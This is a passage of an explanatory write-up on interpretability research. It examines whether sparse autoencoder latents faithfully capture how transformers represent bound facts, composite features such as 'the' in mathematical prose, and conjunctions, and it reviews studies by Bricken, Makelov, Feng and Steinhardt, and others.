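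The team also checked that the model uses the address. They gave another fact's comma the address that matched the question. Two commas now matched, and the model became uncertain between their payloads. When the team also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's payload. On average, the right answer's score went from 24.46 above the other answer's to 24.49 below it.

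### One latent per pair, or one per part

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* then trained autoencoders with 1,024 latents, about eight of them active at a time. One autoencoder read the address head's output and explained 99.9 per cent of the variance. Another read the residual stream after the first layer, which contains both address and payload, and explained 99.7 per cent. The paper reports that the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on reconstructions.

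To find out whether single latents matched the parts of a fact, the team used the F1 score. Take a latent and a class of inputs, such as those where the entity is Alice. The latent's precision $P$ is the share of its activations that fall in the class, and its recall $R$ is the share of the class on which it fires. The score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is 1 only if the latent fires on every member of the class and on nothing else. The team took the highest score of any latent for each class, then averaged these scores over classes of the same kind. The table compares their results with the scores two ideal dictionaries would get if there were 100 entities and ten relations, all equally common.

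| What the latent should match | Where | Ideal factored dictionary | Ideal dictionary of pairs | Trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Address head | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.585 |
| Relation | Address head | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.778 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.195 |
| Payload | Residual stream | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.958 |

If the address is additive, the model has no direction for a pair beyond the sum of its parts, so a faithful dictionary shouldn't have a latent for the pair. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* instead presents the lack of clean latents for whole addresses as something that autoencoders miss. In a perfect factored dictionary, the latent for Alice fires on all ten of Alice's pairs. For any one of those pairs, it has perfect recall and a precision of one in ten, which gives an F1 score of 0.18, close to the trained autoencoder's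 0.195.

The residual-stream autoencoder had too few latents for every pair to have its own. It would have needed 1,100 latents, one for each of the 1,000 pairs and one for each of the 100 payloads.

The close match between 0.195 and 0.18 may still be a coincidence, since many bad dictionaries would also score poorly on pairs. The write-up describes the address as less compact in the residual stream than at the address head, so the latents for its separate parts may also have been worse in the residual stream.

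The main shortfall is in how well the autoencoder recovers entities and relations separately. At the address head, a factored dictionary needs only 110 latents, with two active at a time, and the autoencoder had far more latents and far more active at once. Its scores of 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations are much higher than a dictionary of pairs would get, but well below 1.

The high limit on active latents may have contributed to this. It allows about six more active latents than the autoencoder needs, so the autoencoder can represent one entity with several latents that are also active for other entities, and reconstruct the address just as well. Training then does not favor one latent per entity. Repeating the experiment with a limit of two or three would show whether the limit matters.

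The F1 scores may also understate the quality of the latents. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that F1 ignores how strongly a latent fires. A latent that fires strongly for Alice and faintly for half of the other entities would score only about 0.04, even though its activation strength would identify Alice perfectly.

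The write-up connects these results to the dark matter that Wattenberg and Viégas warned of, but doesn't call them a full example. The reconstructions contain the address, since the model solved the task with them, but the autoencoders lack a simple correspondence between single latents and the parts of the address.

### Order in the strength of a latent

Strength matters even more when the model uses a magnitude code, as the toy transformer in *Order by Scale* does. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes autoencoders trained on such a model, whose task was to copy two inputs in the right order. In one autoencoder, one latent's value had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98 per cent of the latents, the correlation was between -0.004 and 0.004.

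Scaling this latent swapped 49.8 per cent of all the model's outputs, or 77.8 per cent of those where the latent was active. Scaling can't change a latent whose value is zero, so these figures imply that it was active about 64 per cent of the time. Knowing that it is active therefore tells us little about the order. Someone who only looked at the inputs that activate it would probably dismiss it as too general to mean anything.

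This isn't the dictionary that a magnitude code should produce in theory, which has no separate latent for order. One possible explanation for a single order latent is that the inputs also carry vectors for their positions, $p_1$ and $p_2$. If attention gives the first input a weight of $\alpha$ and the second the remaining $1 - \alpha$, the output contains

$$\alpha p_1 + (1-\alpha)p_2 = p_2 + \alpha(p_1 - p_2)$$

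whatever the inputs are. The direction $p_1 - p_2$ would then measure $\alpha$ directly, and order would be an ordinary linear feature that varies in strength. This is only a guess about the toy model. The result also concerns one latent in one autoencoder, so it isn't clear how often training produces a latent like this.

### "The" in a hundred contexts

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known composite latents in real text, including the one for "the" in mathematical prose. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a small transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text.

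Smaller dictionaries often had one latent for a word or for a type of text, while larger ones had latents for a specific word in a specific type of text. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite, but only if enough latents can fire at once, which the sparsity penalty here discouraged.

Bricken and colleagues had not expected so many latents like the one for "the" in physics. In their terms, such a latent belongs to a local code like Thorpe's, whereas a compositional code would have separate features for "the" and physics. The model may have a compositional code that the sparsity penalty turned into a local one, in which case better methods might recover the separate features. Or the model itself may use a local code.

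They believe the model uses a local code to some extent, because it allows sharper predictions. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, its score for each possible next word would be the sum of two contributions, one for words that follow "the" and one for words common in physics.

Adding contributions can already produce fairly sharp predictions. Suppose each contribution adds 3 to the scores of certain words. A word raised by both gains 6, and after the softmax it is about 20 times as likely as a word raised by only one. But in an additive code, replacing "a" with "the" must shift the balance between any two next words by the same amount in physics as in mathematics, so the code can't capture differences in how the two subjects use articles. Bricken and colleagues found that their larger dictionaries distinguished "the" from "a", which tend to precede slightly different nouns.

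The model's design also makes a local code more likely than in most models. The autoencoder reads the neurons of the MLP layer, which is the last nonlinear step before the model computes the scores. Any combination of "the" with physics that a sum can't produce must therefore happen by that layer. A deeper model could keep the two separate at one layer and combine them at a later one.

The words that these latents promote don't show whether a latent matches one direction in the model or merges two. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the scores of "denominator" and "theorem", one for machine learning raises "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra and topology raises "quotient" and "subgroup". These effects make sense even though the autoencoder had no information about them during training, which is evidence that the latents reflect something the model uses.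 But a latent that merged a direction for "the" with a direction for algebra would promote much the same words.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. It had many latents for single tokens, but the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for most of the others. This suggests that latents for a word in a particular kind of text depend on what the model has learned, not just on the statistics of the text. The control doesn't show whether the model learned the combinations or only the separate features.

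Some of these latents may not represent combinations. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose also fires on "this" and on adjectives such as "special", which often precede nouns too. It could represent a single property, that a mathematical noun is coming up. To test for a conjunction, researchers could measure the interaction term for "the" and "a" in physics and mathematics, then check whether removing it makes the model's predictions less sharp.

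### Two names and their order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues compared autoencoders with a simpler dictionary computed from labelled examples. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved. Roughly, some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on its identity and position, and the last group uses this information to copy "Mary" rather than "John".

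The labelled dictionary describes each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations over all the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average $\bar{a}$. They then approximated the activation for a sentence as

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{once: Mary}} + u_{\text{twice: John}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

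This code is additive by design. Mary has one vector for sentences where her name appears once and another for sentences where it appears twice, so the dictionary contains echo features. With 100 names, it has 202 vectors, of which three are active. Using a separate vector for every combination of two different names and an order would require 19,800 vectors.

To edit an attribute, the researchers subtracted its current vector and added the one for the new value. They compared this with a more drastic edit, replacing the activations with those from a sentence that had the new value. For every attribute edit they tried, GPT-2 predicted the same next word under both methods in more than 80 per cent of cases. For the repeated name this is weak evidence, because the prediction was often the same even without an edit. For the other two attributes, the results show that separate vectors for names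 and order account for most of the effect on predictions, though they leave some room for interactions.

Makelov and colleagues also tried describing the sentences with other attributes. One alternative could in principle express more than the three separate attributes, but the vectors it produced approximated those attributes' vectors. This is further evidence that GPT-2 doesn't rely much on special vectors for combinations in this task.

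Since latents might not match the separate attributes, the evaluation also scored each one against combinations of a name with the order, and against groups of names. Many latents matched one of these descriptions well. Keeping only the latents with F1 scores of at least 0.6 often preserved much of GPT-2's performance. A good score for a name in a particular order doesn't show that the combination is a feature of GPT-2, since the labelled dictionary achieved better control without vectors for such combinations.

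The autoencoders were much less useful for editing. Those trained on sentences from the task could change the order and, to a small extent, the name that appears once, but they needed more changes than the labelled dictionary, which needs to replace only one vector. Autoencoders trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents, and did no better than a control whose latents had random directions, fixed before training on the task. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their autoencoders exhaustively, so these results aren't an upper limit on what the method can do.

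The study found two reasons why an autoencoder may fail to recover separate attributes. One is occlusion, in which an attribute with a longer vector can hide another. The query of one attention head contained two names, one that appeared once in the prompt and one that appeared twice. Removing either name's contribution affected the answer by about the same amount, but the autoencoders found many latents for names that appeared once and hardly any for names that appeared twice. The vectors for names that appeared once were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders found more latents for the repeated names.

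Occlusion might also explain why the payload in the toy transformer's residual stream scored 0.958 while the address was harder to find. If payload vectors are longer than address vectors, an autoencoder may learn the payloads at the expense of the addresses. Measuring the lengths or shrinking the payload vectors before training would be a simple way to check.

The other problem is over-splitting. The order of the names has only two values, but the autoencoders often used ten or more latents for it. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same order, and these groups had no obvious meaning. Someone who examined only one of these latents might easily mistake it for a conjunction of the order with certain names.

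Makelov and colleagues doubt that overfitting fully explains splitting, because different training runs and datasets produced latents that were more similar than expected by chance. They reproduced splitting with artificial data drawn from two round clusters. On this data, a randomly initialised autoencoder with enough latents can achieve a lower loss than the obvious dictionary of one latent per cluster, regardless of the sparsity penalty or the amount of data. They accept that splitting may sometimes be the best sparse description of the activations, but a large number of narrow latents isn't evidence that the model makes equally narrow distinctions.

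### Binding in large language models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have checked a sparse autoencoder's latents against binding identifiers in a large language model, or against the addresses that such models use in long lists. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is related work that uses similar terms for a different problem. It trains autoencoders on GPT-2 so that particular latents correspond to concepts chosen by people, and it uses "binding" a relation to mean assigning that relation to a latent.

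Identifiers may be difficult for an autoencoder to recover. It encodes one token's activation at a time, but an identifier is useful only because it matches another one elsewhere in the text. *Priors in Time* (2026) argues that standard autoencoders implicitly treat concepts at different tokens as independent, although language models' activations are correlated in ways that depend on context. Identifiers also seem to lie in a continuous subspace, which an autoencoder might divide among many latents, as one did with the order of names in GPT-2. If identifiers are short compared with the vectors for the names and countries they accompany, occlusion could also hide them.

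Researchers could test whether an autoencoder has separate latents for the identifiers that bind people to countries. They could run an existing autoencoder on activations before and after adding the vectors that Feng and Steinhardt used to exchange two people's countries, note which latents change, and try to produce the same exchange by changing only those latents. If the same few latents work for every country, the autoencoder has separate latents for the identifiers. If the latents differ from country to country, each combines a country with a place in the list, even if the model represents the two as a sum.

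## What a faithful dictionary should contain

Suppose this test found latents that each combine a country with a place in the list. Whether that is a fault depends on what the dictionary is for. If it is meant to describe the model, we can call it faithful when its latents match the parts of an activation that later layers use separately. Any information that later layers use must appear in some latent, and changing one latent must affect the model as if only one property had changed. A latent that merges red and circle fails the second requirement, because switching it off removes both.

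### Reconstruction, sparsity and readability

A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately without being faithful. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* points out that if a dictionary has more latents than the activation has dimensions, many different sets of latent values produce the same activation. An autoencoder therefore needs another rule for choosing among them, usually sparsity, but nothing guarantees that later layers divide up the activation in the sparsest way.

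Outside language, *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 dictionaries by adding their directions to a model's activations. All steered the model better than random directions of the same length, but some did much better than others, and reconstruction error did not predict which. Results varied so much between training runs that testing a single dictionary would have shown little.

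A latent can also belong in the dictionary without being easy to interpret. A latent for "first pair in the list" would fire in texts about countries, boxes and fruit, and a reader might not see what those texts have in common. It would still belong if the model used it to match names with countries. An obvious meaning isn't enough for a latent to belong, because the latent might represent an accidental combination that the model doesn't use.

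The task alone doesn't determine what a faithful dictionary should contain, because two models can do the same task in different ways. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers to complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB. They averaged the activations at the last token of the example pattern, separately for each rule, and used the difference to try to switch the rule. When any token could play either role in training, this changed the model's answer to the other rule's answer 98 per cent of the time. When each token always played the same role, it almost never did. Both models were nearly perfect on prompts like those they had trained on, but only the first needs a dictionary with a latent for the role that is independent of the token.

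### Only the factors

The simplest proposal is that a dictionary should contain only separate properties, or factors. Such a dictionary is small, can describe combinations absent from its training data, and lets researchers change an object's colour without affecting its shape. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls the merging of latents undesirable because it makes the description sparser without adding information.

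If trained dictionaries worked this way, the latents for "yellow shovel" would be those for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026) tested this by putting up to five adjectives before a noun and recording which latents were active at the noun. In toy data with known features, wide enough autoencoders followed this pattern. In language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's latents.

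This doesn't mean that the models represent a yellow shovel as anything more than yellow plus shovel. In the model that Bolik and colleagues describe in most detail, about 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. Counting active latents also gives a weakly active latent the same weight as a strongly active one. Absorption, in which a narrow latent fires in place of a broad one, is probably not the main cause of the loss, because autoencoders designed to reduce absorption lost latents in much the same way. Measuring the interaction term for yellow shovels, with red shovels and yellow buckets for comparison, would show whether the model's own vectors differ from a sum of colour and object.

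A more basic objection is that models sometimes store information about a combination beyond its separate properties. CLIP's image vectors still identified most objects after researchers subtracted the separate properties. A dictionary of factors would omit this information, even if the model could not choose the right caption without it.

### Factors and the conjunctions that the model uses

A dictionary could instead contain the factors plus a direction for each conjunction that has an interaction term and affects what the model does. This covers cases where a model needs an explicit conjunction, without adding a latent for every pair of properties that co-occur.

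A faithful dictionary would split composite latents into the features they combine. In the earlier example, a red circle has the vector (1, 0, 1, 0, 0.8), with the last entry for the conjunctive feature. A composite latent for red circles would point in the direction of the whole vector, but the conjunctive feature makes up only 0.64 of the vector's squared length of 2.64, or about 24 per cent. The rest comes from red and circle, which the model also uses for other objects, so the dictionary would have separate latents for red, circle and the conjunctive feature.

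The list of conjunctions is difficult to draw up because it depends on the list of factors. If researchers forget a factor, it can look like a conjunction, as basketball could in the comparison of athletes' names. The list of conjunctions also depends on the layer, since a model may compute a conjunction in one layer and no longer use it a few layers later.

*PolySAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder that could represent some conjunctions without giving them latents of their own. Its decoder adds terms for interactions between latents to the usual weighted sum. A simple version for red and circle would be

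$$\hat{x} = b + z_r d_r + z_c d_c + z_r z_c\, d_{rc}$$

where $z_r$ and $z_c$ are the latents' activation values. The direction $d_{rc}$ contributes only when both latents are active. This works for one object at a time, but if a vector contains a red square and a blue circle, red and circle are both active and the product term wrongly adds the direction for red circles. The decoder can express a conjunction, then, but it can't work out which properties belong together.

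### Relations between vectors

A more radical view is that a list of directions is the wrong form for a dictionary, because some of what a model represents is a relation between vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas give an example from BERT, an early transformer. For two words with vectors $t_i$ and $t_j$, earlier researchers found a fixed matrix $M$ such that

$$\|Mt_i - Mt_j\|^2 \approx d(i,j)$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. No latent that reads one word at a time can represent this distance, since it depends on both words. Binding identifiers raise the same problem, since each one matters only through its match with another.

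Even at a single token, directions may be too restrictive. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each autoencoder design makes its own assumptions about the shape of concepts. ReLU autoencoders assume that a flat boundary can separate one concept from the others. TopK autoencoders assume that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. In both artificial data and real activations, the autoencoders missed concepts that broke these assumptions. One of the paper's examples of a concept without a flat boundary is the onion code of small recurrent networks, in which the strength of a direction indicates a token's position.

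Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on differences between tokens' vectors. We can work out what this would give for binding identifiers. If a name and a country use the same vector $b(k)$ for identifier $k$, the difference between their activations is

$$f_A(a) - f_E(e) + b(k) - b(k')$$

When the two tokens belong together, their identifiers cancel in the difference. A latent for an identifier would therefore fire only for mismatched pairs, and its inactivity would indicate a match. This could work, but the difference would still include the contents of both tokens, which would need their own latents.

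The main drawback of dictionaries of relations is that there are many more possibilities to search. A text of 1,000 tokens has almost 500,000 pairs of tokens, and researchers would have to choose which kinds of matrix to look for. Abandoning directions altogether also seems unnecessary. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's reader used ordinary probes to find names and countries, and used a matrix only to match each name to its country. A list of factors and a few matrices may be enough for this kind of binding.

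### A worked example

Suppose a model keeps track of up to five people and their countries, chosen from 100 names and 100 countries. At one layer, the activation at each name or country is the sum of a vector for its content and one for its identifier. Three dictionaries could describe the pairs:

| What each latent stands for | Latents | Active per token | Latents that change when two countries trade places |
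|---|---|---|---|
| A name, a country or an identifier | 100 + 100 + 5 = 205 | 2 | The same two identifier latents, for any countries |
| A name or country together with its identifier | 200 × 5 = 1,000 | 1 | Four latents specific to those countries |
| A name together with its country | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 1 | Four latents specific to those people and countries |

The count of 205 assumes that names and countries share their identifier vectors. Feng and Steinhardt allow them to differ, which would raise the total to 210. If the identifier were only a position along one direction, as in the experiments on order in lists, a single graded latent could replace all five identifier latents, for a total of 201. If the model also copied each name to its country's token through a fixed matrix, there would be another 100 echo features.

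Both the 205 shared latents and the 1,000 composites can reconstruct the activations exactly, and a sparsity penalty favours the composites. The activation at "France" contains nothing about the person, so none of the 10,000 pair latents could distinguish "Alice–France" from "Carol–France" at that token.

Suppose a prompt says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, and we exchange the identifiers at the two countries using a vector averaged over many other prompts. If the model stored "Alice–France" as a unit, this vector should either leave its answers unchanged or reduce them to chance, so accuracy should be near 1 or near 0.5. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, accuracy fell almost to 0, and it recovered when they exchanged the names' identifiers as well. This rules out the 10,000 pairs as a description of what the model used.

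The other two dictionaries both allow for reversed answers, but they differ in whether the same edit should work for every country. With 205 latents it should, because France and Thailand share the identifiers. With 1,000, moving France from first to second place involves different latents from moving Thailand, so there's no reason to expect one edit to work for both. Two results favour the 205-latent dictionary. Feng and Steinhardt's averaged vector worked for countries chosen at random, and identifiers from a task about coloured shapes partly worked for countries too.

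Researchers could also look for this structure in a trained dictionary of composites. If the direction of each of the 500 country latents is the sum of a country vector and an identifier vector, the directions span at most 104 dimensions (100 + 5 − 1). If each combination has an unrelated direction, they could span up to 500.

### Whether identifiers look random

Wattenberg and Viégas doubt that dictionary learning could find identifiers. A model can tell which identifiers match as long as those within a single text are far enough apart. It could therefore use different vectors in every text, which would look like noise to an autoencoder.

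Feng and Steinhardt's averages are strong evidence against this, at least for their prompts. If each prompt used fresh random identifiers of length 1, the difference between two of them would have a length of about 1.41, but the average of 500 such differences would have a length of only about 0.06 and point in a random direction. Adding that average to an activation should do almost nothing, but adding the measured average reversed the answers. The identifier for the second pair must therefore be much the same from one prompt to the next, so it would appear often in the activations used to train an autoencoder.

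The worry may still apply to ordinary text. The 500 prompts shared a template, so the second pair always appeared in the same kind of sentence. Novels don't present people in a fixed sequence of pairs, and the partial transfer between tasks suggests that identifiers vary somewhat with the wording.

Stable identifiers may also depend on training. Li and Webb trained networks on a binding task and found that data diversity determined whether a binding-identifier mechanism emerged. The architecture made no difference, and signs of the mechanism appeared even in networks without attention. So it would be unwise to add identifiers to a model's dictionary without first checking that the model uses them.

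### How to judge a composite latent

The interaction term gives researchers a way to decide whether a composite latent is justified. For a latent that fires on red circles, they could proceed as follows:

1. Write sentences about objects in several colours and shapes, and average the activations for each combination at the layer and token where the latent fires.
2. Calculate the interaction term for red circles against each other colour and shape, and average the results. The averaging reduces the influence of any special feature that another object has.
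3. Compare its length with what noise would produce. If single activations typically lie a distance $s$ from their average, and each combination has $n$ sentences, noise alone gives the interaction term for one set of four combinations a length of about $2s/\sqrt{n}$.
4. Remove any part that lies along the directions for red, circle or other known factors, and call the rest $u$. This prevents rescaling, or a forgotten factor such as basketball, from passing as a conjunction.
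5. Subtract $u$ from activations for red circles in new sentences. Ask the model questions that depend on the combination, and others that depend only on the colour or the shape.
6. Repeat the test with a random vector of the same length, then add $u$ back and see whether the original answers return.

Switching off the composite latent would be simpler, but it would remove red and circle along with $u$. The model would probably do worse on all the questions, whether or not it had a conjunctive feature.

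| Result | What to do with the latent |
|---|---|
| No $u$ beyond noise | Replace it with latents for red and circle |
| $u$ exists, but removing it changes nothing | Replace it in the same way, and record $u$ as a trace that the model doesn't seem to use |
| Only answers that depend on the combination change | Keep latents for red and circle, and add one for $u$ |
| Answers about colour or shape change as well | Check whether $u$ still contains part of a factor |

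To use the procedure, someone must guess which properties a latent combines and think of a question whose answer depends on the combination. This is easy for coloured shapes and sums of two digits, but harder for "the" in mathematical prose, where the relevant behaviour is a slight change in the probabilities of many words.

### Breaking latents into smaller ones

Judging tens of thousands of latents one by one would take a long time. Leask and colleagues tried to break them up automatically. They trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. It learned to rebuild each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 smaller parts, using four on average. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E.

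The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions. If all the directions were random, the best four of 2,304 would explain only about 5 per cent of a vector with GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, so the latents share a lot of structure. Many of the parts resembled latents from an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. To test whether the parts made sense, the researchers gave another language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

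Larger dictionaries also contain latents that aren't composites. When Leask and colleagues moved latents from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768, some improved the reconstruction because they represented something the smaller dictionary had missed. One of these was a latent for the phrase "make sure".

In the worked example, a meta-SAE would ideally reduce the 1,000 composites to 205 parts, but it would not similarly reduce 10,000 unrelated directions for pairs. A real meta-SAE is trained for sparsity like any other sparse autoencoder, so its parts may themselves be composites. The 45 per cent that it doesn't explain could be error, or it could include the very conjunctive features that a dictionary ought to keep. The facts that GPT-2 can reproduce about Einstein presumably don't all follow from "German" and "scientist". Researchers could replace his latent with the sum of its parts and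 see which of those facts the model can still reproduce.

Wattenberg and Viégas proposed using a single matrix to pair up echo features but didn't test the idea, and a test could easily give a false positive. In a space of 768 dimensions, some matrix maps any 768 linearly independent directions exactly onto any other 768, so a perfect fit for the 100 names in the worked example wouldn't be evidence for the proposal. A better test would fit the matrix to some pairs and check it on others, or take the matrix directly from the weights of an attention head that copies names.

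### Latents assigned in advance

Yang and colleagues' method, AlignSAE, avoids the search by assigning meanings to certain latents in advance. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about 1,000 invented people, then trained an autoencoder with 10,000 free latents and six reserved for relations such as birth city and university. After ordinary training, they added losses that encouraged the correct reserved latent to fire, discouraged the free latents from carrying the same information, and made the reserved latents useful for predicting the answer.

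At the sixth layer, the right latent fired most strongly for every test question, and for 91 per cent of questions with new wording. To test whether the latents could control the model, the researchers added the direction for a different relation. GPT-2 would then name someone's university when asked for their birth date. This worked 85 per cent of the time in their main results table, although the paper's abstract gives 95 per cent. Success fell to 23 per cent when the edit was five times the best strength.

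Removing parts of the training shows how far readability and control can come apart:

| Training | Right latent fires, new wording | Edits that work |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91% | 85% |
| Without the loss that separates reserved and free latents | 69% | 5% |
| Without the loss for predicting the answer | 17% | 72% |

Guessing among six relations would also be right 17 per cent of the time. The last row needed an edit 50 times as strong as the first, so that version is hardly a practical alternative. The middle row is a warning because its latents usually identified the relation but almost never controlled the answer.

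Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match between relations and latents comes from their training objective and may not reflect how GPT-2 stores relations. This limits what we can learn about composites from the method, because researchers could successfully train a reserved latent for "red circle" even on a purely additive code, just as they could train a probe. Reserved latents would be more informative about identifiers. Researchers could train one for each list position using half of the countries, and if these latents could then exchange the other half, that would be evidence for the 205 shared directions.

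### Whether latents' effects add up

Even a dictionary of separate factors doesn't guarantee that changing two latents will have the sum of their separate effects, because later layers are nonlinear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often it does. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed different subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They then predicted some measure of the model's behaviour, $g$, from the set $S$ of latents that remained:

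$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

The additivity residual is the share of the variation in $g$ that the best such formula leaves unexplained. It is 0 if effects simply add up.

The residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often small. In the main comparison, which covered three models and six tasks, the formula ranked new subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised this to 0.996. The researchers also rotated the 16 directions within the space they span, without changing their total. The residual was higher for the rotated directions in all 18 comparisons, rising from 0.02 to 0.12 in one of them. This is good evidence that trained latents are closer to what later layers read than arbitrary directions in the same space.

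Effects combined much less predictably when the researchers added 16 directions to steer a model on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.59 without terms for pairs and 0.78 with them. Steering may push activations outside their usual range, where the model's responses to separate latents are a poorer guide to its response to the combination.

A large residual doesn't mean that the dictionary needs composite latents. Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of identifiers is an extreme example, although it involves edits at different tokens. Accuracy is about 1 after both exchanges or neither, and about 0 after only one, so the best additive formula predicts 0.5 in every case and the residual is 1. Yet the activations are close to sums of contents and identifiers. The interaction arises later, when the model compares the identifiers.

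A small residual doesn't rule out merged latents either. A latent that combines red with circle and another that combines French with formal could have perfectly additive effects, as long as later layers respond to the two latents independently. When two latents do interact, researchers still have to find out whether the activation contains an extra direction for the combination or later layers combine two separate ones. Subtracting $u$ and running the model again would help distinguish the two cases.
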